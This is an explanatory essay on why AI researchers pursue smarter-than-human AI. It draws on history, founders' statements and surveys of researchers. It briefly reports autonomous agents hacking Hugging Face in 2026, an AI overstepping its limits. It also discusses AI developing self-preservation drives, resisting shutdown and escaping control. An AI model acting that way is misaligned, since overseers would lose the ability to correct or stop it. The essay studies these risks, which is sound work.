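# Why AI Researchers Try to Build Smarter-than-Human Systems, and Whether They Have Thought It Through

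## The goal of smarter-than-human AI and the question about motives

Smarter-than-human AI, or superintelligence, is artificial intelligence that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built it yet, but several companies are trying to, usually by first building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches humans across most intellectual work. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind. People in the field call them frontier laboratories because they train the most capable AI models.

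Some of the people who lead this work have said that it could end in catastrophe, even human extinction, yet they continue to pursue it. Outsiders, and a fair number of insiders, have therefore asked what motivates these researchers, and whether they have thought the goal through or have found arguments for something they were going to do anyway.

### Builders who warn

Sam Altman supplied the best-known example in 2015, shortly before he helped found OpenAI and became its co-chair. In a blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1* (2015), he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He argued that a machine pursuing some unrelated goal could wipe people out because it had a use for their resources, much as people wash bacteria off their hands without malice. He also wrote that humanity might not be able to survive the arrival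 of such a machine. That June he told an interviewer that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" but that there would be great companies in the meantime (Galef, *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’*, 2015).

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would kill everyone, collect more such statements in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Elon Musk, the other co-chair of OpenAI at its founding, had warned that AI was "far more dangerous than nukes" and later started his own AI company. In June 2025 he said he had held back for years, then concluded that the technology was coming with or without him and that he would rather take part than watch. He thought the result would most likely be good for humanity, but said that if it wasn't, "I'd at least like to be alive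 to see it happen".

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation at 10 to 25 percent. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with the standard bridge engineers aim for, which is less than one chance in 100,000 of serious structural failure over fifty years. Even the low end of Amodei's range is ten thousand times that. The comparison is limited because engineers have thousands of bridges to learn from, whereas the AI figures are guesses, as Yudkowsky and Soares say. Still, it is strange for the person in charge to guess even 10 percent, and that needs explaining.

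The warnings continued after the companies grew large. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety lead at Anthropic, wrote, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. The same month Altman and Amodei told world leaders that AI could outpace humanity's ability to control it, as Compton and Lachter reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs warn AI could threaten humanity without safeguards* (2026). In November Anthropic sold its shares to the public. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* describes the sale as the biggest initial offering in history. On November 30 Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and also want limits on how capable superintelligence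 becomes relative to people.

A few people would see no puzzle here, because they do not think the worst outcome would be so bad. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system by reward), has asked whether it would be so terrible if AI systems took over and killed everyone, given that humans also replaced earlier species. The puzzle concerns the others, who say they want humanity to survive.

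### Where the goal came from

The idea is much older than the companies. In 1950 Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid much of the theoretical groundwork for computing, proposed testing machine intelligence by whether a computer could pass for a person in written conversation. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, he expected that once machine thinking had started "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". He also said people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, lists the talk as an early statement of the idea that machine takeover would quickly follow machine intelligence.

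In another 1951 remark, which Wilks quotes in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (2019), Turing imagined that people might control the machines by turning off the power at strategic moments, but would still feel "greatly humbled" as a species. *Mocking AI Panic* (2015) reports that he called the prospect remote, though "not astronomically remote", and expected it within the next thousand years if it happened at all. Turing was making forecasts in these remarks, not urging anyone to build such machines.

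*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the statistician I. J. Good, opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good, who had worked with Turing on German codes during the Second World War, gave talks on the subject in October 1962 and January 1963 and finished the paper in May 1964, according to a note of his reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*.

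Good (1966, usually dated 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could then design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good therefore drew the often-repeated conclusion that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make.

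Good added the condition that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from his book *Our Final Invention*, notes that later writers usually leave out both the opening sentence and this condition. He also points out that Good relied on the machine to explain how to control it, and did not assume that people would know. The machine would therefore have to be cooperative before anyone had learned how to keep it that way, and Good's condition gives no method for making it so.

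Good thought ultraintelligent machines might solve the problems "created by microbes and men", along with the social problems the machines would cause. In a 1962 chapter he had already named two such social problems, overpopulation once disease was gone and unemployment once cheap robots arrived. He also argued that building a machine of merely human ability would waste money, since having children is an easier way to produce human intelligence, but that perhaps double the cost might buy ultraintelligence. *All quotes from Irving John Good's* reprints a passage in which he thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, which did not happen.

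Companies took up the aim some decades later. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with the stated mission of solving intelligence and using it to solve other problems. Legg did not think this was safe. *Making Sense of the Death Race* quotes his reply to an interviewer who asked for his probability of human extinction within a year of something like human-level AI: "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%".

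OpenAI followed in December 2015. Its founders wanted to advance digital intelligence in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole" and to spread it as broadly and evenly as possible. Within days, Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) quoted these aims and objected to them with a parable. The elites of an imaginary world send every household instructions for building an atomic weapon so that no one country can monopolise them, and within a week both hemispheres are destroyed.

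Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that he and his co-founders grappled with the risks and benefits of the technology from the start. In his account, they thought that not building it would deprive people of its benefits or hand it to authoritarian states, and that building it too fast would be reckless, so they looked for a middle way in which AI companies would compete on safety. Because this is a founder's recollection five years later, it is better evidence of how Anthropic explains itself now than of what its founders thought in 2021.

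### How far systems have come by late 2026

For most of this history, researchers could work on AI without taking the end point seriously, but that has become hard. Anthropic stated in the filing for its share offering that Claude wrote over 90 percent of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026, and that each version of the model speeds up the development of the next. Anthropic was selling shares when it made these claims, and the percentage of code contributions does not measure how much people directed the work. The Business Times reported that, outside the laboratories, AI models now find security holes in software and propose solutions to long-standing mathematical problems. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) mentions an AI-written solution to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians have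 failed to prove since 1859, but a claim this large needs stronger support than trade press coverage.

Progress toward smarter-than-human AI is uneven. In *AI #197*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (TheZvi) found GPT 6.2 Astra, the newest frontier model at the start of December, more intelligent than its predecessors but less useful in many ways, and he mostly kept using an older rival. No system yet meets the definition of superintelligence, and OpenAI still writes about it as something in the future. But loss of control is no longer a purely theoretical worry, because in the summer of 2026 autonomous agents developed by OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anyone who joins a frontier laboratory now is choosing to work on superintelligence when it may arrive while they are employed there.

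### What moves them, whether they have examined it, and whether they are right

People who ask "Why would anyone build this?" usually want to know what causes researchers to pursue the goal, whether they have examined it, and whether it is a good goal. Answering one of these questions doesn't necessarily answer the others.

Suppose two researchers, Ana and Ben, work at the same laboratory. Ana entered the field because she was curious about how arithmetic can learn to translate French, and on most days curiosity still motivates her. She also has good reasons for her work, which she tested by writing them out and giving them to the most hostile colleague she could find. She dropped one project when she couldn't answer his objections. Ben owns no shares and has spent ten years thinking about the ethics of superintelligence. Even so, he has wrongly concluded that building it is right, because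 he relies on a false premise about how easily people will control it.

Philosophers distinguish between *motivating reasons* and *justifying reasons*. A motivating reason is the consideration a person actually acts on. A justifying reason counts in favour of an act, whether or not it motivated anyone. The prospect of curing diseases counts in favour of building advanced AI even if nobody in the industry cares about the sick, though other considerations may outweigh it. Musk's wish to be alive to see what happens may well motivate him, but it gives the rest of humanity no reason to accept the risk. The same consideration can also be both kinds of reason. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that he began as a biologist looking for treatments for diseases that had affected him and his family, and joined AI in 2014 because he thought it would speed up that work more than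 anything else.

People's choice of work has causes other than their motivating reasons. A student may end up working on language models because the only professor with an opening that year worked on them, though she wouldn't cite this to justify her career. People can also be sincerely mistaken about what motivated them, so asking them is only a start.

Good's motives are hard to pin down, even though his life is well documented. His 1965 paper puts human survival first. Barrat suspects this was because of the Second World War. Computing machines had helped to defeat Germany, and by the early 1960s, with the Cuban Missile Crisis and the rest of the Cold War, the world seemed to need saving again. In a 1996 interview, Good traced the paper to his interest in artificial neural networks, computer models loosely patterned on the brain, one of which IBM had asked him to evaluate in 1960. These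 explanations could all be true. Then in 1998, aged 82, he wrote a biographical note in which he suspected that "survival" in the paper's opening sentence should read "extinction". He now thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings. His change of mind is relevant to whether the goal was a good one, but it does not show that he was insincere or careless in 1965.

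Arguments about living researchers often confuse the questions. Amodei says he came to the "haunting question" of whether to work in the field at all after he had joined it and understood the risks. Part of his answer was that the size of the risk depends on the choices of those who build and govern AI, so how to build it matters as well as whether to build it. Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei has to take this position, since nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. That may be a good reason to look hard at how Amodei came to his view, but it is not evidence that the view is false. Mowshowitz also objects to the view itself. He grants that careless developers make matters worse and that safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems, but he considers even Anthropic's standard of care "woefully inadequate" for what is coming.

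The same reasoning applies to critics of the laboratories. A person might be right to oppose superintelligence even if he opposes it because it threatens his career or because all his friends do.

### Academics, laboratory staff and founders

The term "AI researchers" covers people in very different positions, so a claim about one group's motives can be false of another. Many academic researchers study problems with no direct connection to superintelligence. Until about 2020, they and the field's other scientists set much of its direction, largely out of curiosity. A survey of people who publish at academic conferences may describe academics well but provide very little evidence about the handful of people who start AI companies.

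Staff at frontier laboratories build and test the models, but most did not choose the company's goal, only whether to join and whether to stay. *Making Sense of the Death Race* describes how an OpenAI employee might reason that if the company is going to endanger the world, it will do so with or without them, and that staying brings a six- or seven-figure salary. This reasoning has some force for a replaceable engineer but less for Altman in 2015, because OpenAI would not have existed without its founders. A founder can say that some other company would have done the same, but that is a larger claim about the whole industry and needs its own evidence.

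Staff also disagree with one another and with their employers, and some who believe in the danger stay while others leave. Hubinger kept working at Anthropic after writing of AI killing all humans, but a colleague resigned that same month, warning that the industry had not taken in the "civilizational stakes" of rushing towards superintelligence (Chivers, *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, 2026). Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, then spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, 2026).

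Founders choose the goal, raise the money for it and speak for the company, and most of the famous warnings come from them. A public warning might also impress investors, recruits and legislators, so it is weaker evidence of a founder's motives than the same words in a private letter. Some people have been both scientists and founders. Ilya Sutskever, while a scientist at OpenAI, warned that the first AGIs might put their own survival above all else if nobody programmed them correctly. After he left, he founded a company called Safe Superintelligence.

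## What AI researchers say they want

Most AI researchers who answer surveys don't give superintelligence as their goal, although the founders of frontier laboratories talk about it often. But the surveys mostly reach academics and include very few of the people who build the most capable systems.

### How many have the goal

In *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) asked researchers to choose the goals of their work, with no limit on how many. Between November 2024 and January 2025, they collected 303 complete responses from people in natural language processing (getting computers to handle human language), machine learning, neuroscience and other fields. Of these respondents, 72.5 percent chose adding to scientific knowledge, 58.1 percent chose creating practically useful technology, 21.8 percent chose discussing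 how technology and society interact, and only 16.2 percent chose creating intelligent technology.

Even those 49 people may not want a machine that is smarter than a human. Over 80 percent of respondents thought intelligence involves generalising, adapting and reasoning, which many animals do to some degree. When Højer and colleagues asked which of various creatures and machines were intelligent, more respondents picked ants than picked current language models. A researcher who counts ants as intelligent could reach the goal with a machine far below human ability. The question can also miss people who do want superintelligence. Amodei says he joined the field to speed up the search for treatments, so he could honestly tick only "practically useful technology".

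The sample is a bigger problem. It included 240 people who worked or studied in academia and 59 who worked in industry, with some doing both. Højer and colleagues recruited them through social media, mailing lists and their own networks. They suspect that 16.2 percent is too high, because a survey about intelligence attracts people who care about intelligence. That seems right for academics, but the figure might be far too low for staff at OpenAI or Anthropic, and 59 people from all of industry are too few to tell.

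Only 29 percent of respondents considered current language models intelligent, but those who wanted to create intelligent technology were more likely to. The association was modest (a Cramér's V of about 0.21, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one). People may take up the goal because today's systems convince them that it is within reach, or those who already have the goal may judge progress towards it generously. Højer and colleagues asked everyone only once, so they can't tell which came first. However, respondents who gave AI as their main field were among the most sceptical that current models are intelligent.

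Other surveys use the term AGI, but their questions are hard to interpret. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) found that 58 percent of researchers in natural language processing agreed that AGI should be an important concern for their field. A "concern" might be something to aim for or something to guard against, and each respondent used their own definition of AGI. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. In that survey, 23 percent prioritized pursuing AGI directly, and 77 percent prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit. Amodei would presumably say that Anthropic is doing both. Still, 23 percent is a sizeable minority, especially since 76 percent of the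 members thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI.

### How fast they want it

O'Donovan and colleagues also ran a much larger survey of their own at University College London. In June and July 2024 they invited 99,516 people, picked at random from those who had posted AI papers to an online archive since 2020. About 7,600 started the survey, hence the reported response rate of 7.6 percent, but the team analysed answers from only 4,260, or 4.3 percent of those invited. Of those 4,260 people, 77 percent worked in universities or research organisations.

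In response to one survey question, 29 percent of researchers agreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible and about 40 percent disagreed, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025). A press summary is a weak source for exact figures, but these suggest that no majority favours maximum speed. The question was about AI in general, so the answers don't show how many researchers want smarter-than-human systems. A doctor could agree just because she wants software to find tumours sooner, and someone who badly wants AGI could disagree because he thinks haste would ruin it.

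The survey asked about AGI separately, without defining it. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 51 percent agreed AGI was inevitable, 24 percent disagreed and the rest did neither. Those who thought it inevitable were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. The first view doesn't imply the second, since people who think a big earthquake is inevitable don't usually want it to come sooner. General optimism about the technology may explain the link, since Tech Brew reports that people who thought AGI inevitable also more often saw greater benefits than risks. Or people may find it easier to believe something is inevitable when they would like to build it. They can also use the belief to justify taking part, as Musk did.

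Respondents who thought AGI was inevitable were keener on speed, but they were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment (getting AI to act on human values) as their biggest worry. Five percent did, compared with 1 percent of those who thought AGI was not inevitable. These group figures can't show whether the same individuals both favored speed and had this worry, but they make it less likely that the enthusiasts had simply never heard of the danger.

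These answers are more than two years old, and systems have improved a great deal since. A newer poll by the news site Cybernews reached only 103 researchers, between October 1 and 9, 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* says nearly 40 percent of them wanted to slow the development of the most advanced AI. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) says more than half wanted to slow or stop it, probably based on the same poll. Wanting to slow down is a stronger position than not wanting to go as fast as possible, so researchers may have become more cautious since 2024, but a small media poll with different questions can't establish that.

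Playtech also reports that 22.3 percent of the respondents believed AGI already exists, with AGI defined as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. For them, the question of whether to build AGI comes too late. Only 5.9 percent thought superintelligence exists, so pollsters asking whether people want the field to go further would now do better to ask about superintelligence.

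### What worries them

The worries people raise unprompted give some idea of what they have been thinking about. The University College London team asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 written answers by hand. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6 percent), misuse (9.9 percent), misinformation (8.8 percent) and the effect on jobs (7.1 percent). Existential risk accounted for 3.4 percent. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that this share was about the same in industry as in academia, and sees the results as a corrective to media hype about extinction.

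This result doesn't show that the other 97 percent are unconcerned about existential risk, because the question allowed only one worry. A researcher who thinks extinction is quite possible but expects a flood of fake videos next year may well write about the videos. The team also put related answers in separate categories, including alignment and control (4.0 percent), advanced AI (2.0 percent), general safety (1.6 percent) and human disempowerment (1.0 percent). Adding these to existential risk gives at most 12 percent, because some answers fell into more than one category. That is still a minority, but it is three or four times the figure for existential risk alone.

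Researchers give much more alarming answers when asked directly about extinction. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, asked them in December 2024. The 1,489 respondents gave a median estimate of 10 percent and an average of 18 percent for the chance of human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. About a tenth of the researchers AI Impacts contacted responded.

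O'Donovan and colleagues dislike this kind of question. They criticise an earlier AI Impacts survey for treating researchers as experts with special insight into the future, for asking them to estimate the probability of extinction, and for coming from an organisation focused on existential risk. They have a point, since someone who has never considered the matter can still enter a number. But a question that lets people name only one worry also hides most of what they believe. The two results are compatible if many researchers think extinction is a real possibility but don't spend much time thinking about it. If so, a good part of the field has a belief that ought to matter a great deal to its choice of work and has done little with it. This is a guess, though, because the two surveys had different respondents.

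### What they know of the case for danger

In 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, Vael Gates interviewed about 100 AI experts, presented them with the standard arguments that advanced AI could be catastrophic, and asked what they thought. Field (2025) later transcribed 42 of these interviews for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and used a language model to pull out the main objections. Some interviewees thought AGI was too far away to worry about. Others thought future systems would be tools without goals of their own, or that people could always turn them off.

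These objections are about whether the technology is dangerous, not why anyone would want it. A person could accept every one of them and still see no point in building AGI. Interviews of this kind also can't easily show how much thought lies behind an answer. An interviewee who says "we could just turn it off" may have reached that view after a year of reading or thought of it ten seconds earlier, and the transcript will look the same.

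Field turned the objections into survey statements and emailed the survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Of these, 111 (about 10 percent) responded. The survey defined AGI as AI that is better than the best human scientists at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Such AI would be smarter than humans in those subjects, so Field came closer than the other surveys to asking whether researchers want what the frontier laboratories are trying to build.

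Respondents could say that people should never build AGI, should build it eventually but not soon, should build it soon but not as fast as possible, or should develop more powerful and general systems as fast as possible. AI safety researchers mostly chose "eventually, but not soon". People in industry were more divided, and Field writes that "36" of them preferred rapid development. This must be a percentage, because the sample included fewer than 36 people from industry. The shares Field gives for each occupation fit a total of 86 people, which would mean 14 from industry, five of whom preferred rapid development. A survey this small can suggest how attitudes go together but not how common they are in the industry.

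Respondents' attitudes fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a *controllable tool*. They tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can switch them off if they misbehave, and that talk of catastrophe is overblown. They also wanted AGI sooner. Others saw advanced AI as an *uncontrollable agent* that would develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and they tended to want more caution. On a five-point scale of agreement with "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", those who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4 and those who never wanted it averaged 1.8.

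To researchers who believe AI is a tool that people can always switch off, wanting AGI looks fairly reasonable, no stranger than wanting a better microscope. The important question is whether they have good grounds for this belief, and Field tried to find out how much they knew.

Most respondents to Field's survey knew little or nothing about *instrumental convergence*, one of the basic arguments for thinking that advanced AI might be dangerous. It is the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as avoiding being switched off, because these help with almost any goal. Field states in the abstract that only 21 percent of respondents had heard of it, but in the detailed results 21 percent is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Another 63 percent had never heard of it or had only heard of it, and the remaining 16 percent must have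 known a little. The share who had heard of it was therefore higher than 21 percent.

Respondents tended to be less worried if they knew less about concepts such as *scalable oversight*, which means ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Among people who knew this concept well or fairly well, 15 percent agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism about the danger may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it.

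A respondent might want AGI soon because she believes people could always switch it off, without ever having heard the argument that a system with almost any goal would have reason to stop them. Her goal would be partly unexamined, because she hasn't considered one of the main objections to it. It would be alarming if several people like her were running a laboratory.

Researchers may have thought about an idea without knowing the term for it. In Field's survey, 51 percent agreed that sufficiently advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control. Many people who couldn't explain "instrumental convergence" had therefore accepted something close to its conclusion. They might have worked it out alone or picked it up from a novel.

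Many respondents also may not have wanted AGI or thought it was near. Only 27 percent agreed that existing machine learning methods can produce it, and 42 percent thought it too far away to be worth worrying about. A researcher who works on speech recognition and thinks AGI is a century away isn't being careless about her own goal if she hasn't read about AGI safety, though she may be wrong about the timing.

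Knowledge and worry were also fairly weakly connected. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so each accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in the other. Some of this may be because worried people go on to learn about the subject. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a Cambridge fellowship programme in AI safety, and people who apply to such a programme are likely to be worried already and to learn the vocabulary afterwards.

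Field's survey offered a partial test of whether knowing the arguments changes researchers' minds, because each respondent read one of four randomly assigned passages. These included a summary of the alignment problem by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and a news article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Average opinion moved slightly towards concern, but the data weren't strong enough to show that the passages had made a difference. If ignorance of the arguments were the main reason for indifference, one would expect a bigger effect. But few people would change their view of their own field after reading a short passage in a questionnaire.

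The people who worried most also had a gap in their knowledge, as they knew slightly less about machine learning in practice. If an enthusiast's goal is suspect because he doesn't know about instrumental convergence, then a critic's objection is also suspect if she doesn't know how AI systems are trained, though either of them could still be right.

### Inside the frontier laboratories

Palisade Research, a nonprofit, has interviewed people who are missing from most of these surveys. It filmed interviews with 22 people and has published 12, all with current or former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to SMARTmania. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at about 50 percent. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at DeepMind, puts it at 10 percent or more, which he calls "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post, *AI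 researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*).

Palisade asked why people with such views stay. Nanda answered that he would leave if he didn't believe that his work directly reduces the risks. This is a good reason to work on safety at DeepMind, but it isn't a reason for DeepMind to build superintelligence. Nanda could give the same answer even if he thought the whole enterprise was a mistake, so his working there doesn't show that he wants superintelligence. Jeffrey Ladish, who used to work at Anthropic, left because he thought AI development needs real government oversight.

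These interviews don't show how common such views are. Palisade acknowledges that it found people through its own contacts, that people with something to say were more likely to accept, and that members of safety teams are overrepresented. A researcher who works on making models faster, thinks the risk is small and would rather get on with the work is probably less likely to appear in a video about extinction. There may be many such researchers, and a handful of interviews with safety researchers can't show what they want.

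### What the answers can show

Self-report is decent evidence of what people think they are doing. Højer and colleagues promised anonymity, so an academic who ticked "adding to scientific knowledge" but not "creating intelligent technology" had little to gain by lying. About five in six respondents left the second option blank, even though the survey probably attracted people interested in intelligence. It is fair to conclude that most academic researchers in these fields don't think of themselves as trying to build intelligent machines, let alone superintelligent ones.

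What laboratory staff say about superintelligence can affect their jobs, their friendships and their employer's reputation. Mary Phuong of DeepMind told Palisade's viewers that they should be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her.

Low response rates add to the uncertainty, even about academics' views. In the University College London survey, the 29 percent of respondents who wanted AI developed as quickly as possible amounted to about 1,200 people, out of nearly 100,000 invited. Those who didn't respond may or may not have similar views.

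The questions also leave out most of the motives a person might have. Højer and colleagues did not list earning a good salary, impressing one's peers or enjoying a hard problem among the goals. Respondents could write these in under "other", where 4.6 percent wrote something. A longer list would help only up to a point, because people can be sincerely wrong about their own motives.

It is even harder to tell when researchers arrived at their reasons. A researcher who says in 2026 that she works on AGI to cure diseases may have chosen the work for that reason, or may have thought of it only after a friend asked why she did it. She might not remember which. Nearly everyone in these surveys had already chosen a career, so to find out, somebody would have to ask students what they think of superintelligence before they choose one, then ask the same people again several years later.

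## Curiosity and the wish to create a mind

Some motives for building AI don't depend on what AI will do for the world. A researcher may find the problem so interesting that she would work on it even if the result never helped cure a disease. Surveys provide only weak evidence of this motive, because someone who ticks "adding to scientific knowledge" may feel a duty to humanity or may enjoy the work. A few prominent scientists have described it more openly.

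### "Technically sweet"

J. Robert Oppenheimer led the Los Alamos laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. In 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission held a hearing on whether he should keep his security clearance, partly because he had opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. On April 13 he testified that "when you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it" (Polenberg, 2002, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*). He added that people argue about what to do with it only after they have succeeded technically, and that this had happened with the atomic bomb.

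Oppenheimer was explaining in this remark how his view of one weapon had changed, though people usually quote it as a confession on behalf of all scientists. In October 1949 he chaired a committee of scientific advisers who all opposed the crash programme. They thought it had a better than even chance of producing the bomb within five years, but they didn't want the weapon to exist. Members Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". Oppenheimer and the others hoped that by holding back, the United States could set an example and limit total war. By early 1951 physicists, above all Edward Teller, had much better ideas about how to build the bomb. Oppenheimer testified that he couldn't well imagine the committee's report having the same tone if its members had known this in 1949.

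President Truman ordered the programme in January 1950, and Oppenheimer said the committee never again raised the moral and political questions in its reports. Its members apparently thought the President had settled the matter. They dropped the subject a year before the design became elegant, so its elegance probably doesn't explain why the moral objection disappeared unanswered.

Oppenheimer also gave a strategic explanation in the same testimony. He said that with the later technical knowledge, the committee would have thought it almost hopeless to keep the weapon out of enemy hands, and should have recommended developing it at full speed. A neat design is exciting, but it is also evidence that a rival can build the weapon. His testimony doesn't separate the appeal of the physics from the fear of the Soviet Union. He was also defending himself, under oath, against the charge of having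 obstructed the bomb, so he had good reason to stress how readily he would have supported one that worked. Still, he had managed about a thousand scientists at Los Alamos, so his opinion of what scientists are like deserves some weight.

### Hinton's answers

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's language models, used to borrow Oppenheimer's remark. At a Royal Society conference in 2015, he told the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had written a book on the dangers of superintelligence, that he didn't expect anyone to achieve AI before 2070. He said he was "in the camp that is hopeless", because he thought political systems would use AI to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, Hinton said he could give "the usual arguments", but "the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

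Raffi Khatchadourian overheard this exchange and reported it in *The Doomsday Invention*, his New Yorker profile of Bostrom and the Future of Humanity Institute. The blog post *Horikoshi among us today* (2015) reproduces the passage. Hinton's answer is unusually good evidence of a motive because it reflected poorly on him. He had just said that he expected the technology to do harm, and he could have given a more respectable answer but chose not to.

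But it was also a stock reply. The blog post *‘The Godfather of AI’ Quits Google and Warns of Danger Ahead* quotes a 2023 New York Times report that Hinton used to paraphrase Oppenheimer whenever people asked how he could work on something dangerous. The reply may have been true, or it may just have been a handy way to end an awkward conversation. The danger also seemed remote, since Hinton would have been 122 in 2070.

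By 2023 he had stopped using the line. He left Google that year to speak freely about the risks, and said he regretted his life's work. According to Fortune (2023), he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't. His calling it an excuse suggests he thought it was a weak justification.

Geoffrey Hinton's later statements vary. In December 2024 he said he felt no guilty regret, meaning regret for doing something you know at the time you shouldn't do. He said he would do the same again in the same circumstances, but wished he had thought about safety earlier (CKPG Today's *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thoughts of AI safety sooner* (2024)). He has since put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 percent. In a more recent interview with The Guardian he said "it might be that we would have been better off never developing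 it" (Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'*).

Hinton's claim about guilty regret is hard to reconcile with the conversation in 2015, when he did expect serious harm. Perhaps he never concluded that he should stop, or never thought for long about whether he should. In that case he could honestly say that he hadn't knowingly done wrong. Two short quotations aren't enough to establish this, but it would also explain why he wishes he had thought about safety earlier.

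For most of his career, Hinton may not have had much fear to overcome. The journalist Robert Wright, who interviewed him in 1983, remembers him as an enthusiastic advocate of an unfashionable approach. Wright thinks Hinton took decades to fully appreciate its implications (*I interviewed the ‘Godfather of AI’ in 1983*, 2026).

Hinton, the best-known pioneer of artificial minds, mostly wanted to understand the brain. In the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, he traces his interest to about 1965, when a school friend told him that the brain might spread memories across many neurons, much as a hologram spreads an image. He says he has been thinking about how the brain works ever since. In *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*, he told CBS News that he had dreamt of winning a Nobel Prize for working it out, but he won one without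 having done so. Understanding the brain doesn't require superintelligence, and a small network that learned the way a child does might have suited him better than a huge one that drafts contracts.

Hinton thinks other researchers are similar. He told Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*, that they have "little goals", such as getting a computer to recognise things in images or generate convincing videos, rather than starting from the future of humanity. This would explain how a field can move towards superintelligence although few of its members say they want it. Each solves a problem that is interesting in its own right, and the systems become more capable as a result.

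Little goals explain much less about the founders of DeepMind, who set out to solve intelligence from the start. They also don't explain why anyone pays for the data centres. Hinton says the motive there is money, and he told The Guardian that Altman, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta understand the risks and don't care. He may be right, but he attributes curiosity to his own profession and greed to the bosses, when researchers can also be motivated by money.

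### When the work is its own reward

Psychologists call a motive *intrinsic* when a person does something for its own sake, and *extrinsic* when she does it for something else, such as pay. People who do crosswords mostly have intrinsic motives, since a solved crossword has no practical use.

*Bootstrapping Developmental AIs* (2023) quotes two accounts of curiosity, the intrinsic motive that matters most here. Loewenstein (1994) described it as a feeling of deprivation that people get when they notice a gap in their knowledge. Kidd and Hayden (2015) suggested treating it as a drive for information, comparable to wanting food or water. On either account, a curious person wants the answer whether or not it will do anyone any good. If Loewenstein is right, people might also be more tempted by a problem once they can see exactly what is missing. This could be part of what Oppenheimer meant by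 "sweet", because the hydrogen bomb went from a vague and ugly problem in 1949 to a clearly defined one by 1951.

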